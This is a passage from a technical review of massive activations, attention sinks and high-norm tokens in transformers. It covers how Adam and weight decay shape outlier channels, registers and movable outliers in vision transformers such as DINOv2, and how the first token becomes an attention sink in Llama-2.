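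They also trained two smaller models, with 51 million weights. Channel 207 was the largest in one and channel 263 in the other, but channel 399 was among the top three in both. Two random sets of three out of 512 channels would overlap less than 2% of the time, so either this was a coincidence or something besides chance slightly favours certain channels. The number of sink channels, the layer where they first appeared and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds.

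The carriers settle early in a run. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that were largest at the end were already the three largest at about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the smaller model, the largest channel was first 221, then 308, and then 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000 onwards. The same three channels were also the largest in ten unrelated passages of text. Someone who studied only a finished model would see a channel that is very large for every input, and could easily mistake it for part of the design.

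A carrier can also share its role with others. In Pythia-410m at training step 16,000, removing any one of the three channels lowered the average share of attention on the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tried to make the role unnecessary by splitting the residual stream in two. Layers could write to and erase from one stream but could only add to the other, which held the model's final answer. If large values form only because a single stream has to hold both scratch work and the answer, the add-only stream should have stayed free of them. A large value still formed there, concentrated on the first token. The largest channel value was 22 in the split model, compared with 828 in an ordinary model of the same size.

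Vemula concludes that the model rebuilt something it needs. A simpler possibility is that the protected stream received a copy from the scratch stream, which had its own large value in the same channel, 22. The protected stream gets its content from the scratch stream through a learned map that initially copies every channel unchanged.

### Why the large values sit on single channels

The accident in the worked example is a single number from the start, but it is less obvious why a large signal in a transformer should occupy one channel instead of spreading over hundreds. Every block reads from the residual stream and writes to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to compensate gives a network that computes the same function. If no direction is special, a large signal should contribute only about 1/√d of its length to each of the d channels, which is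 less than 3% for 1,280 channels.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied this puzzle in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Their model had 200 million weights and 1,280 channels, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels with extreme values. They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, and the kurtosis of the vectors in this model was far higher.

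They then tested possible causes:

- Ordinary layer normalization treats the channels slightly differently from one another. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats them all alike, and the large values remained.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour some coordinates. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, so the model did not rely on its original coordinates.
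- In a further experiment, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

In the last experiment, large values appeared in the rotated coordinates, where the blocks did their computing, when all blocks used the same rotation, but the effect almost vanished when each block had its own. The layers evidently produce the large values together, and only if they share axes. Since training worked equally well either way, the alignment with single channels seems to be a side effect.

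Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause, because it rescales every stored number separately, but they did not consider the question settled. Adam's path depends on the choice of axes used to describe the network. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves the weights along that line, while a method that takes equal-sized steps along every axis with a nonzero gradient moves them along (1, 1). If one rotates the axes so that the first lies along the gradient, the same gradient becomes (5, 0), and both methods move the weights along it.

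The choice of coordinates has a large effect on training with Adam in practice. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) started two transformers that computed the same function but whose coordinates inside the attention heads differed by a rotation. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention scores differed by 56%. Under plain gradient descent, they remained equivalent except for rounding error.

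Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested Elhage's suspicion by training the same small language model twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the neutral value with Adam but stayed at the neutral value throughout with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

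That comparison still changes two things at once, because Adam adapts its step sizes and does so channel by channel. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separated the two with OrthoAdam, which performs Adam's rescaling in randomly rotated coordinates. In a model with 130 million weights, ordinary Adam gave a kurtosis of 140 and OrthoAdam gave 3.0, with almost the same accuracy. Adaptive steps alone therefore do not explain the large values, and their alignment with the channels matters. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that weakening Adam's rescaling also reduces the large values.

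Adam is only part of the explanation. Kaul and colleagues obtained the value of 3.0 only after they also changed the attention formula so that a head no longer had to distribute its full weight. With the usual formula, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis from 142 to 20 at ordinary tokens, but only from 515 to 447 at the first token. The extreme values at the first token evidently have another cause, connected with attention. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers on an artificial task and found that switching from Adam to plain gradient descent removed the unusually long vectors at the first token but not the attention sinks. The optimizer seems to strongly influence the carriers, but at least part of the role exists without it.

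### What keeps the channels large

In the worked example, the error rises by w²δ² if a shifts by δ, so training should push a disturbed signal back toward its original value. McClendon and colleagues tested this on their 51-million-weight model. They set the weights that write into its largest channel to zero and resumed training, and the channel grew back. When they doubled those weights instead, the channel shrank back.

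The correction evidently depends more on the length of the token's whole vector, to which several channels contribute, than on any single channel. McClendon and colleagues compared doubling the largest channel with scaling up the top 16 channels together to make the vector equally long. Within 300 steps, training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, even though the first had distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much.

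Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, trace the pressure on that length to attention itself. A head passes information from token s to each later token t in proportion to the attention weight aₜₛ. During training, the gradient flows back in the same proportions. If gₜ is the gradient on what the head delivers to token t, then the vector that token s supplied to the head receives the gradient

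Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

A token that hundreds of others attend to collects gradient from all of them. In the models Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average at the next 31 tokens. Normalization can reduce this gradient. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, and the gradient passing back through it is divided by that length too, so making the vector ten times as long cuts the gradient to about a tenth.

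Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations grow in response to this pressure and dampen it. To test this, they weakened only the gradient that returns through this path and left the network's forward computation unchanged. Massive activations became much smaller, while attention sinks largely remained. This is good evidence that massive activations grow because later tokens use the token that carries them. It is weaker evidence that the growth serves to regulate gradients, because steady pressure could enlarge the token's vector even if the added length did nothing useful.

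The push also has to outweigh weight decay. McClendon and colleagues measured it with what they call the maintaining force. If w stands for all the weights that write into a channel and g for their gradient, the force is

G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²

where ⟨w, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. G is the rate at which the gradient would lengthen w, as a fraction of its present length, so it is directly comparable with the decay rate λ. The weights grow if G is larger than λ and shrink if it is smaller.

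In Pythia-410m, G was around 0.0001 for the large channels, while λ was 0.01. With the raw gradient alone, decay would be about a hundred times stronger, and a higher learning rate would not change this ratio because it multiplies both terms. But Adam divides the gradient by its own typical size, so a gradient that stays near 0.0001 becomes roughly 1, while one that keeps changing sign averages out to almost nothing. The version of Adam used here does not rescale the decay. After rescaling, the force on the large channels was above 0.01, and on randomly chosen channels it was close to zero.

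These measurements come from saved copies of the model and a different set of texts, so they only approximate the forces during the original training. They still help explain how such a faint advantage can last for a hundred thousand steps. In what may be a related effect, the massive activation in a released GPT-2 model fell from 3,000 to 1,000 when Dial resumed training it. He wondered whether this happened because Adam had restarted without its record of past gradients.

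Weight decay also determines when growth stops. McClendon and colleagues continued training their small model from shortly before the peak, with and without decay, on the same data and at a constant learning rate. The median channel size kept rising without decay and fell by 11% with it. Across four decay rates from 0.05 to 0.4, stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and at a lower value. The peak value was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay rate, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved it.

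A simple balance would produce this relationship. Suppose the optimizer's push on a channel of size m falls off as c/m, for some constant c. Decay pulls with strength λm, and the two are equal when

m = √(c/λ)

The same assumption implies that m grows with the square root of time before the peak, and McClendon and colleagues found this growth in the weights. But random steps alone would also fit both observations, because a step of length s at right angles to a vector of length m lengthens it by about s²/(2m), which is proportional to 1/m. The force measurements in Pythia are therefore the better evidence for a steady push.

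The balance does not explain what happens after the peak. At a decay rate of 0.1, the massive activation shrank while the total length of the weights that write into it kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5. McClendon and colleagues could not determine why the same length of weight produced less activation than before.

### Which channels survive

Competing channels shrink over the rest of training. In Pythia-410m, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99% between steps 16,000 and 143,000. The middle-ranked channels shrank one after another, and one that had ranked fourth collapsed. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so they did not simply absorb that loss.

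The worked example explains a head start but not this collapse. With accidents of 10 and 5, the contributions form in the ratio 4:1. If training can also change the accidents and weight decay acts on everything, both accidents shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays 4:1 indefinitely. Something else must drive the smaller channels in Pythia towards zero.

McClendon and colleagues could not find what decides which large channels survive. Adam's rescaling separates large channels from random ones, but the forces on channels that later survived overlapped with those on channels that later collapsed. One survivor even had a negative force on text outside the training data. The gradients on the collapsing channels had not become weaker than those on the survivors. When they compared versions of two smaller Pythia models trained from different seeds, the number of survivors did not depend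 on how much attention the sink received. Early size is a partial guide, since the ranking at step 8,000 correlated with the final one at about 0.5 to 0.7, but it is not known why one channel survives and another of similar size collapses.

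## High-norm tokens in vision transformers

A language model usually puts its massive activation on the first token, which makes it hard to distinguish the activation's role from the token that carries it. This is easier in image models because their high-norm vectors appear in different patches from one image to the next, and researchers have learned how to move them.

### The discovery of the long vectors

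Darcet and colleagues came across these vectors because a newer network did worse than its predecessor at finding objects in pictures. The older network, DINO, learns from images without labels, and a method called LOST can use its internal vectors to pick out objects. The newer one, DINOv2, does well at tasks such as judging depth, but LOST gave disappointing results with it.

In DINOv2-g, the largest version, most patch vectors leaving the last layer have a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. The norms fall into two separate groups, and Darcet and colleagues chose 150 by eye as the cut-off between them. They call the tokens above it high-norm tokens or outliers. The outliers become distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

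The outliers tend to occur in patches that closely resemble their four neighbours, such as patches of plain background. Darcet and colleagues measured this resemblance before the first transformer layer, so it comes from the image rather than from the layers' processing.

A few months earlier, *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) had reported extreme values in background patches of a much smaller vision transformer, with 22 million weights. An attention head in the next layer gave most of its attention to those patches. From each token, a head computes a key vector, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value vector, which is what the token passes on. Those patches had unusually small value vectors. Bondarenko and colleagues concluded that the head had learned to do almost nothing, by putting its attention on tokens that contribute little.

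Darcet and colleagues gave the first detailed account of the long vectors as a class of tokens, and explained them differently. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a finished network's vectors to find out what information the vectors contain. Each probe took one token at a time as input. The class token in the table is an extra token that the network uses to represent the whole image.

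| What the probe had to work out | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| The patch's own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
| The type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| The class of an ImageNet photograph (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

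A high-norm background patch thus identifies the aircraft almost as well as the class token does, though it has lost much of the information about its own pixels and position. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the advantage of high-norm patches over ordinary ones is only about three percentage points. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the ImageNet probe in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found a larger advantage, 68.3% against 50.0%.

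The probe results led Darcet and colleagues to propose that large networks use spare patches for storage.

### Training with registers

If networks take over patches for lack of storage space, extra tokens should make this unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues therefore added tokens called registers, which start from the same learned vector for every image and are discarded at the end. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (which learns from images with captions) and DeiT-III (which learns from labelled images) with and without registers. In all three, the high-norm patches disappeared when registers were added.

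DINOv2 benefited most from registers. Its score for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, rose from 46.6 to 47.9. On VOC 2007, a collection of photographs for testing object discovery, LOST correctly located an object in 55.4% of images, up from 35.3%. DeiT-III also improved at object discovery, from 11.7% to 27.1%, but OpenCLIP fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Segmentation scores hardly changed for either model. One register was enough to clear the visible artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps, though its ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers.

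The registers also took over the outliers' function. In a DINOv2 network without registers, a probe on an outlier identified aircraft with 73.3% accuracy. In a network with one register, a probe on the register reached 71.1%. Probes on ordinary patches reached about 15% in both networks. Long vectors still appeared, now in some of the registers.

Registers have become a common component. *ViT-5* (2026), a design for vision transformers, includes four by default. But registers do not always improve segmentation. In trial runs of a model with 7 billion weights, *DINOv3* (2025) reports a segmentation score of 53.2 without registers and 53.0 with four, while ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.6%.

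### How to move an outlier

Training a second network shows that a register can take over the job, but the two networks differ in many other ways. Jiang and colleagues instead changed the location of the outliers inside a finished network. They worked mainly with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a medium-sized model that cuts images into patches 16 pixels wide:

1. They ran 1,000 images through the network and recorded the longest patch vector after each block. The length jumped after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and strong attention to the same patches followed.
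2. They compared the activity of the neurons in that block at outliers and at ordinary patches. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the outliers.
3. They then searched the preceding layers for neurons of this kind. They marked every patch whose vector was longer than 75, averaged each neuron's activity over the marked patches, and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages. They call these register neurons.
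4. To move the outliers to a patch of their choice, they took each register neuron's highest activity anywhere in the image, copied it to that patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became the outlier and attracted the attention. They could even arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.
5. Finally, they appended a blank token, a vector of zeros, and moved the activity there. The image patches no longer contained any outliers.

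Jiang and colleagues did the same with random neurons, but the outliers did not move, even when the random neurons had the high activity of register neurons. Register neurons have large output weights on the same few channels, including 408 and 579, so their output to the residual stream seems to create the outliers.

With the blank token, OpenCLIP still classified 71.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, as it did before. The same procedure, applied to 45 neurons in a large DINOv2 network, raised object discovery on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a network trained with registers. Much of the harm that outliers do to object discovery therefore comes from their location, and researchers can undo it without retraining.

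An outlier also erases what its patch contained. Jiang and colleagues showed this using photographs of objects with the wrong word written on them. The word misled CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the writing reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the writing (7.6%). An outlier on the main object would presumably do similar damage, so a network benefits from having its outliers on blank background.

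### Replacing the outliers with a constant

A blank token with a long vector could still store information about the image. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues ruled this out by replacing the token with something that cannot store any. They recorded the key and value that every attention head computed from the added token and averaged them over 1,000 images. Then they took the token away, set the register neurons to zero so that no outliers formed, and gave each head its average key k′ and average value v′ as one more item to attend to. For a token with query vector q, which the head compares with the keys, the output becomes

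o = (Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ + exp(q·k′/√d) v′) / (Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) + exp(q·k′/√d))

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the keys and values of the ordinary tokens and d is the length of the list of numbers in each key. Since k′ and v′ are the same for every image, they cannot contain anything about a particular one.

| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3% |
| Register neurons set to zero | 55.6% |
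| Register neurons set to zero, fixed key and value added to each head | 71.3% |

The network classified the photographs by comparing them with the names of the classes. It was not trained further, so training could not have compensated for the change and hidden a loss of accuracy.

A small calculation shows why removing the outliers might harm the network's performance so much. Suppose a head gives an outlier a score of 8 and each of 196 ordinary patches a score of 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the outlier receives 94% of the attention and the patches share the other 6%. Without the outlier, the patches share 100%, and the head adds about 16 times as much of their content to the residual stream as the later layers received in training. Adding a fixed key that also scores 8 returns the patches' share to 6%.

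In this example the repair would work even if v′ were zero, because the head only needs somewhere to put its attention. This is the role Bondarenko and colleagues proposed. But v′ might also add something useful to the output. Jiang and colleagues supplied k′ and v′ together, so their test cannot distinguish between the two possibilities. A third run, with k′ in place and v′ set to zero, could do so.

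The contribution always has the same content, v′, but a head can weight it more heavily for one patch than for another because the score q·k′ depends on the attending token.

### A store of information or a constant bias

The appendix test supports the view that outliers act as a constant bias. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar evidence for trained registers and interprets both these registers and massive activations in language models as biases. Its experiment fixed the registers of four DINOv2 networks at their average values at every layer, whatever the image. In order from the smallest network to the largest, ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7%, from 84.8% to 85.0%, from 86.3% to 86.2%, and stayed at 87.0%.

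The probes do not contradict this, because a network need not use everything a probe can decode from it. A blank patch has little content of its own to preserve, so it might accumulate information about the rest of the image even if no later layer uses that information.

The best evidence that later layers do read it comes from Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*. They first address an apparent problem for the storage view. In the largest DINOv2 network with registers, the register with the longest vector is almost identical for every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). But a few enormous coordinates can be enough to produce such a number. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, though they share only their first coordinate. The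 network's normalization step scales down the enormous coordinates before attention reads the vector, so differences between images can still matter.

Lappe and Giese then restricted the last attention layer so that the class token could attend only to patches or only to registers. In the two smaller networks, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the largest, the registers reproduced it better than the patches did, and a classifier that worked well on the normal output did poorly on the output from patches alone. The last layer of a large network evidently takes much of its information about the image from the registers.

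Yet the largest network loses no accuracy when all its registers are constant, probably because the same information is available elsewhere. The residual stream preserves what the class token collected in earlier layers, and Lappe and Giese deliberately excluded this contribution when they compared registers with patches. The network can therefore normally use registers without needing them, at least for naming the main object in a photograph.

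Varma and colleagues saw a large drop in similarity when they replaced two of a small DINOv2 network's four registers with their averages, which fits badly with the other results. In the 2024 experiment, a network of the same size lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when all four registers were replaced with their averages. Varma and colleagues worked on one layer and measured similarity instead of accuracy, but neither difference obviously accounts for so large a gap.

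Varma and colleagues also report that disrupting high-norm patches lowers similarity by only 0.31%. This result provides little evidence about real outliers, because the study defined high-norm patches as the longest 2.37% of patch vectors in a small DINOv2 network, and Darcet and colleagues found no separate group of long vectors in networks of that size.

Other researchers have shown that registers contain usable information, but they used new networks to read it. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder to reconstruct images from DINOv2's vectors. Its reconstructions were closer to the originals when it received the registers along with all the patches. When they swapped in registers from a recoloured copy of the image and left the patches unchanged, the reconstruction's average colour moved about halfway towards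 that of the copy. The decoder clearly relies on the registers for colour, but DINOv2 itself may have no use for that information.

Registers look less useful for classification. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) describes them as a valuable supplement to the class token. But when Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to the inputs of an ImageNet classifier that already used the class token and the average patch, accuracy fell slightly for two sizes of DINOv2 and rose by only 0.12 points for a third.

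Designers can also design registers to store information. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a network that processes several images together, registers collect information from each image and exchange it across images. Registers can evidently do this, but we cannot infer from this design what outliers do in a network where nobody assigned them a role.

The DINOv3 trials offer a more direct comparison, because one of the 7-billion-weight networks had a learned key and value in its attention heads from the start. If outliers only supply a constant, this network should have had none. It had fewer high-norm patches but still had some, while the network with registers had none. Registers may offer something that a fixed key and value cannot, such as storage. Alternatively, training may keep producing high-norm vectors for a while even when a substitute is available, since these were short runs of 150,000 steps.

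The constant-bias view is therefore well supported for classification, but the 71.3% result comes from a medium-sized network, and Lappe and Giese found that reliance on registers grows with size. ImageNet accuracy would also miss many possible uses. A network could lose information about a scene's lighting or layout and still recognize the dog in it. It would be more informative to make the same substitution in DINOv2-g and include segmentation and depth in the tests.

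### Which networks have outliers

Baxevanakis and colleagues checked how far the original findings extend to other networks and found high-norm tokens in several small ones. The vectors in the base version of OpenCLIP were longer than those in the much bigger "huge" version. Darcet and colleagues had already noticed outliers in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III networks, so their size threshold applies only to DINOv2. Size alone does not determine whether outliers form, and the training method seems to matter too.

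The probes gave more varied results across networks. Baxevanakis and colleagues defined the longest 2% of tokens in each network as outliers:

| Network | Image class, ordinary token | Image class, outlier | Position, ordinary token | Position, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
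| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 37.8% | 100% |

In the first three networks, outliers contain more information about the whole image than ordinary patches do. DINOv2-G is the only one whose outliers contain far less information about position than its ordinary patches, partly because ordinary patches in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M contain so little to begin with. DINOv2-S has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, and classification from its highest-norm tokens is only slightly more accurate than from the rest.

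Swin and PVT process an image in stages, at progressively coarser resolution. In PVT-b2, probes classify images less accurately from outlier tokens than from other tokens, but predict the outliers' positions with 100% accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that the outliers preserve coarse spatial structure, though a probe would also score 100% if they always appeared in the same place. Either way, they behave differently from the outliers in DINOv2-G.

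Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish high-norm tokens from artifacts in attention maps, which are patches that attract a disproportionate share of the class token's attention. The original paper treated the two as one. In DINOv2-L, they found patches that dominate the attention map without having a high norm in the output. This example may partly depend on where they measured the norm. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the outliers in DINOv2-L shrink in the last layer, so they looked for them one layer earlier. The last attention block receives its input before that shrinkage, so a patch with an ordinary norm in the output may still have had a high norm when it attracted the attention.

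Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, provide stronger evidence that high-norm tokens are only part of the phenomenon. For each image, they found the patch whose vector was most similar to the class token and checked whether it lay within a box around the main object. It did in 68.4% of images with a ResNet, an older type of network without attention, but in only 42.7% with a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the high-norm tokens, but the figure was still only 41.5%. For the original DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, it was only 45.3%.

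This preference for the background also appears much earlier than the long vectors do. When Shi and colleagues tracked a vision transformer during training, the share of images with the best-matching patch on the object stayed between about 42% and 44% from the beginning, even as classification improved. They think spreading information about the object into the many background patches is an easy way for the network to reach a correct label. In support of this, restricting every layer's attention to small windows raised the share from 50.1% to 59.8% in a smaller network, though it also lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

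### The job and its location

The location of the outliers does not seem to matter. OpenCLIP performs equally well whether they are in the background, on an added token or absent, as long as the attention heads receive the right key and value.

Darcet and colleagues also found that a software shortcut influenced where outliers appeared. In the official DINOv2 network, outliers appeared more often in certain columns of the image, forming vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens were outliers. During training, the program shrank a 16 × 16 grid of position vectors to 7 × 7 without the smoothing that normally prevents distortion, so some columns received more gradient than others, in a similar striped pattern. When Darcet and colleagues trained networks with smoothing, the stripes disappeared but the outliers remained.

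However, an outlier destroys its patch's content, and the network loses the least information when that patch closely resembles its neighbours. This is probably why outliers tend to appear in blank patches. Training can favour blank patches over informative ones even if it makes no difference which blank patch the network uses.

The role of the outlier tokens seems less incidental than their location. Outliers appear in networks trained on labels, on captions and on images alone, and registers take over the role when they are available. This would be surprising if the role were left over from one particular training run. The attention formula also gives a plausible reason for the role, since every head must distribute a total weight of one among the tokens.

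None of this proves that the role arose because it lowered the loss, and some networks, such as the original DINO, work well without any outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider it an open question what causes the outliers and their high norms.

A feature can also matter during training but hardly matter in the finished network. DINOv3, a network with 7 billion weights, had registers but still developed a few channels with very large values in every patch. Removing these channels from the finished network hardly affected its performance, but a penalty that kept their values small during training made the network worse. Long patch vectors might likewise have been useful during training in a way that no test on a finished network would reveal.

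If the role turns out to be useful, the best candidate for an exaptation is the blank patch, not the long vector. The patch has a token only because the designers cut the whole image into a grid, and the network then used that token for something else. The vector's great length may be a later modification that suits the token to its new role. The timing fits this order, since the preference for background patches is present from the start of training and the long vectors appear only about a third of the way through. But these observations come from different networks, so researchers would have to follow both in a single training run to confirm the order.

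## Massive activations and attention sinks in language models

In language models, the largest activations usually appear in the same place. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found at most four huge values among the roughly 40,000 in a layer's output when Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, processed a short sentence. The largest was around 2,600, while the median was 0.2. All four were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Starting in the layer after these values appeared, the two tokens received most of the attention.

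Sun and colleagues have since worked out how the large values arise and how they lead to attention sinks.

### How a large value becomes an attention sink

The process starts in an early feed-forward block. In Llama models, such a block computes

F(h̃) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h̃) ⊙ W_up h̃)

from the normalized vector h̃ = RMSNorm(h). The three W's are matrices of trained weights, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x when x is large and positive. For tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU hardly changes its input. The block then simply multiplies two linear functions of h̃, so each output channel k is a quadratic function of h̃. In the few channels that become massive, a single direction dominates this function:

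F(h̃)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h̃)² = λₖ d cos²θ

Here s is a unit vector in that direction, θ is the angle between s and h̃, and λₖ is a constant that sets the strength of the amplification. The second form holds because normalization gives h̃ a length of √d. In Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096, so a vector in a random direction has a cos²θ of about 1/4,096. By this formula, a vector exactly along s produces an output about 4,096 times as large. The massive channels all respond to nearly the same s, which explains why they grow together and in fixed proportions.

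In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations appear abruptly in the 4th of 64 blocks. They persist because later blocks only add to the residual stream, and the middle blocks typically add values to the affected channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there.

Each later block normalizes the vector before using it, which removes most of the difference between such tokens. In the Llama-2-7B example, one token has large values of 2,622 and 1,547 (ignoring signs) and the other has 802 and 477. Normalization turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into about 55.0 and 32.7. A typical entry of 0.2 shrinks to between 0.004 and 0.014. Both tokens therefore reach the next attention block as almost the same vector, with two large entries and the rest near zero.

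An attention head computes a token's key by multiplying this vector by a matrix W_K. Since nearly all entries are close to zero, only a few rows of the matrix matter:

k ≈ Σᵢ h̃ᵢ wᵢ

The sum runs over the massive channels, and wᵢ is the row of W_K for channel i. The massive token's key and value vectors are therefore nearly the same for every text. In some heads, training has placed the queries of ordinary tokens closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the massive token receives most of the attention. No sink forms in heads where the queries are not closer to the fixed key.

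Near the end of the network, a feed-forward block (the 62nd block in Llama-2-7B) cancels the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. This is probably necessary because the model must also predict the second token of a text from the first token's vector. If the massive activations remained, the final normalization would shrink everything else in that vector to almost nothing.

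Sinks can form in more ways than the one Sun and colleagues describe, since models they retrained with other normalization steps formed sinks without massive activations.

### Why the first token starts the process

Sun and colleagues tested which tokens can develop massive activations by placing every token in a model's vocabulary in the first position. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.93% of tokens developed them there, but the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them in the first position were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose starting vectors had barely changed from their random initial values.

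The first token is special because of the causal mask, a rule that stops each token from attending to later ones. Designers use it so that the model cannot read the word it is supposed to predict. As a side effect, the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is then exactly 1 in every head, whatever the score, and the whole attention block reduces to a fixed linear map:

F(h̃) = W_VO h̃

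The matrix W_VO, which combines the value and output weights of all heads, is the same for every text. In trained models, it turns the first token's vector towards s. Each later token receives a mixture that depends on the words before it.

The first token's isolation is thus a by-product of the mask, much like a spandrel. The mask provides an opportunity for a massive activation but does not produce one by itself, because the direction s and the map that leads to it are in the trained weights.

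Full stops and line breaks can reach the same state in a different way. According to Sun and colleagues, normalization in the early layers makes their vectors unusually large, and several heads then attend from such a token mostly to itself, which partly reproduces the isolation of the first token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* suggests that overwriting such tokens also loses little information because they have little meaning of their own, which would make them the counterpart of blank patches in images.

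Which token carries a massive activation can depend on the other tokens in the text as well as on position. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a case in Mistral-7B in which the massive activation appears at the first full stop rather than the first token. When the text begins with the special token that marks the start of a sequence, often written BOS, the massive activation moves from the full stop to that token.

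### Early tests of dependence

In 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* tested whether two Llama-2 models depend on their massive activations. The experiment either set these activations to zero or replaced them with their averages over 100 other texts. It did this only in the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the network run as usual.

The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. It also gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

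| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing scores about 40% on these questions, so the models without massive activations had lost essentially all their ability. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect.

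The averages restored performance because the activations hardly vary. The largest one in Llama-2-7B averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The models therefore depend on the massive activations but do not use them to store anything about the particular text. But the averages are also enormous, so the experiment does not show whether the models need such large numbers or only the constant key and value that result from them.

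A year earlier, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had come across the same dependence while trying to save memory. A language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it does not have to recompute them. When Xiao and colleagues limited this cache to the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead, it was 5.40.

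The meaning of a book's first four words is unlikely to matter much tens of thousands of words later. To test this, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and the perplexity was 5.60. The model needed tokens in those positions, but almost any tokens would work.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the attention formula. Without the first tokens, the remaining tokens share all the attention, as the patches in OpenCLIP do without the outliers.

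The oldest token left in the cache does not become the new sink because its cached key and value were computed when it was in the middle of the text and could attend to everything before it. Models do well on the same window if they recompute all its keys and values, though this is slow. Recomputing puts a new token in the first position, where it can attend only to itself, so the process that Sun and colleagues describe can start again.

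Not all models collapse. The next table gives perplexities for caches of the same total size, with 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others:

| Model | Only recent tokens | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
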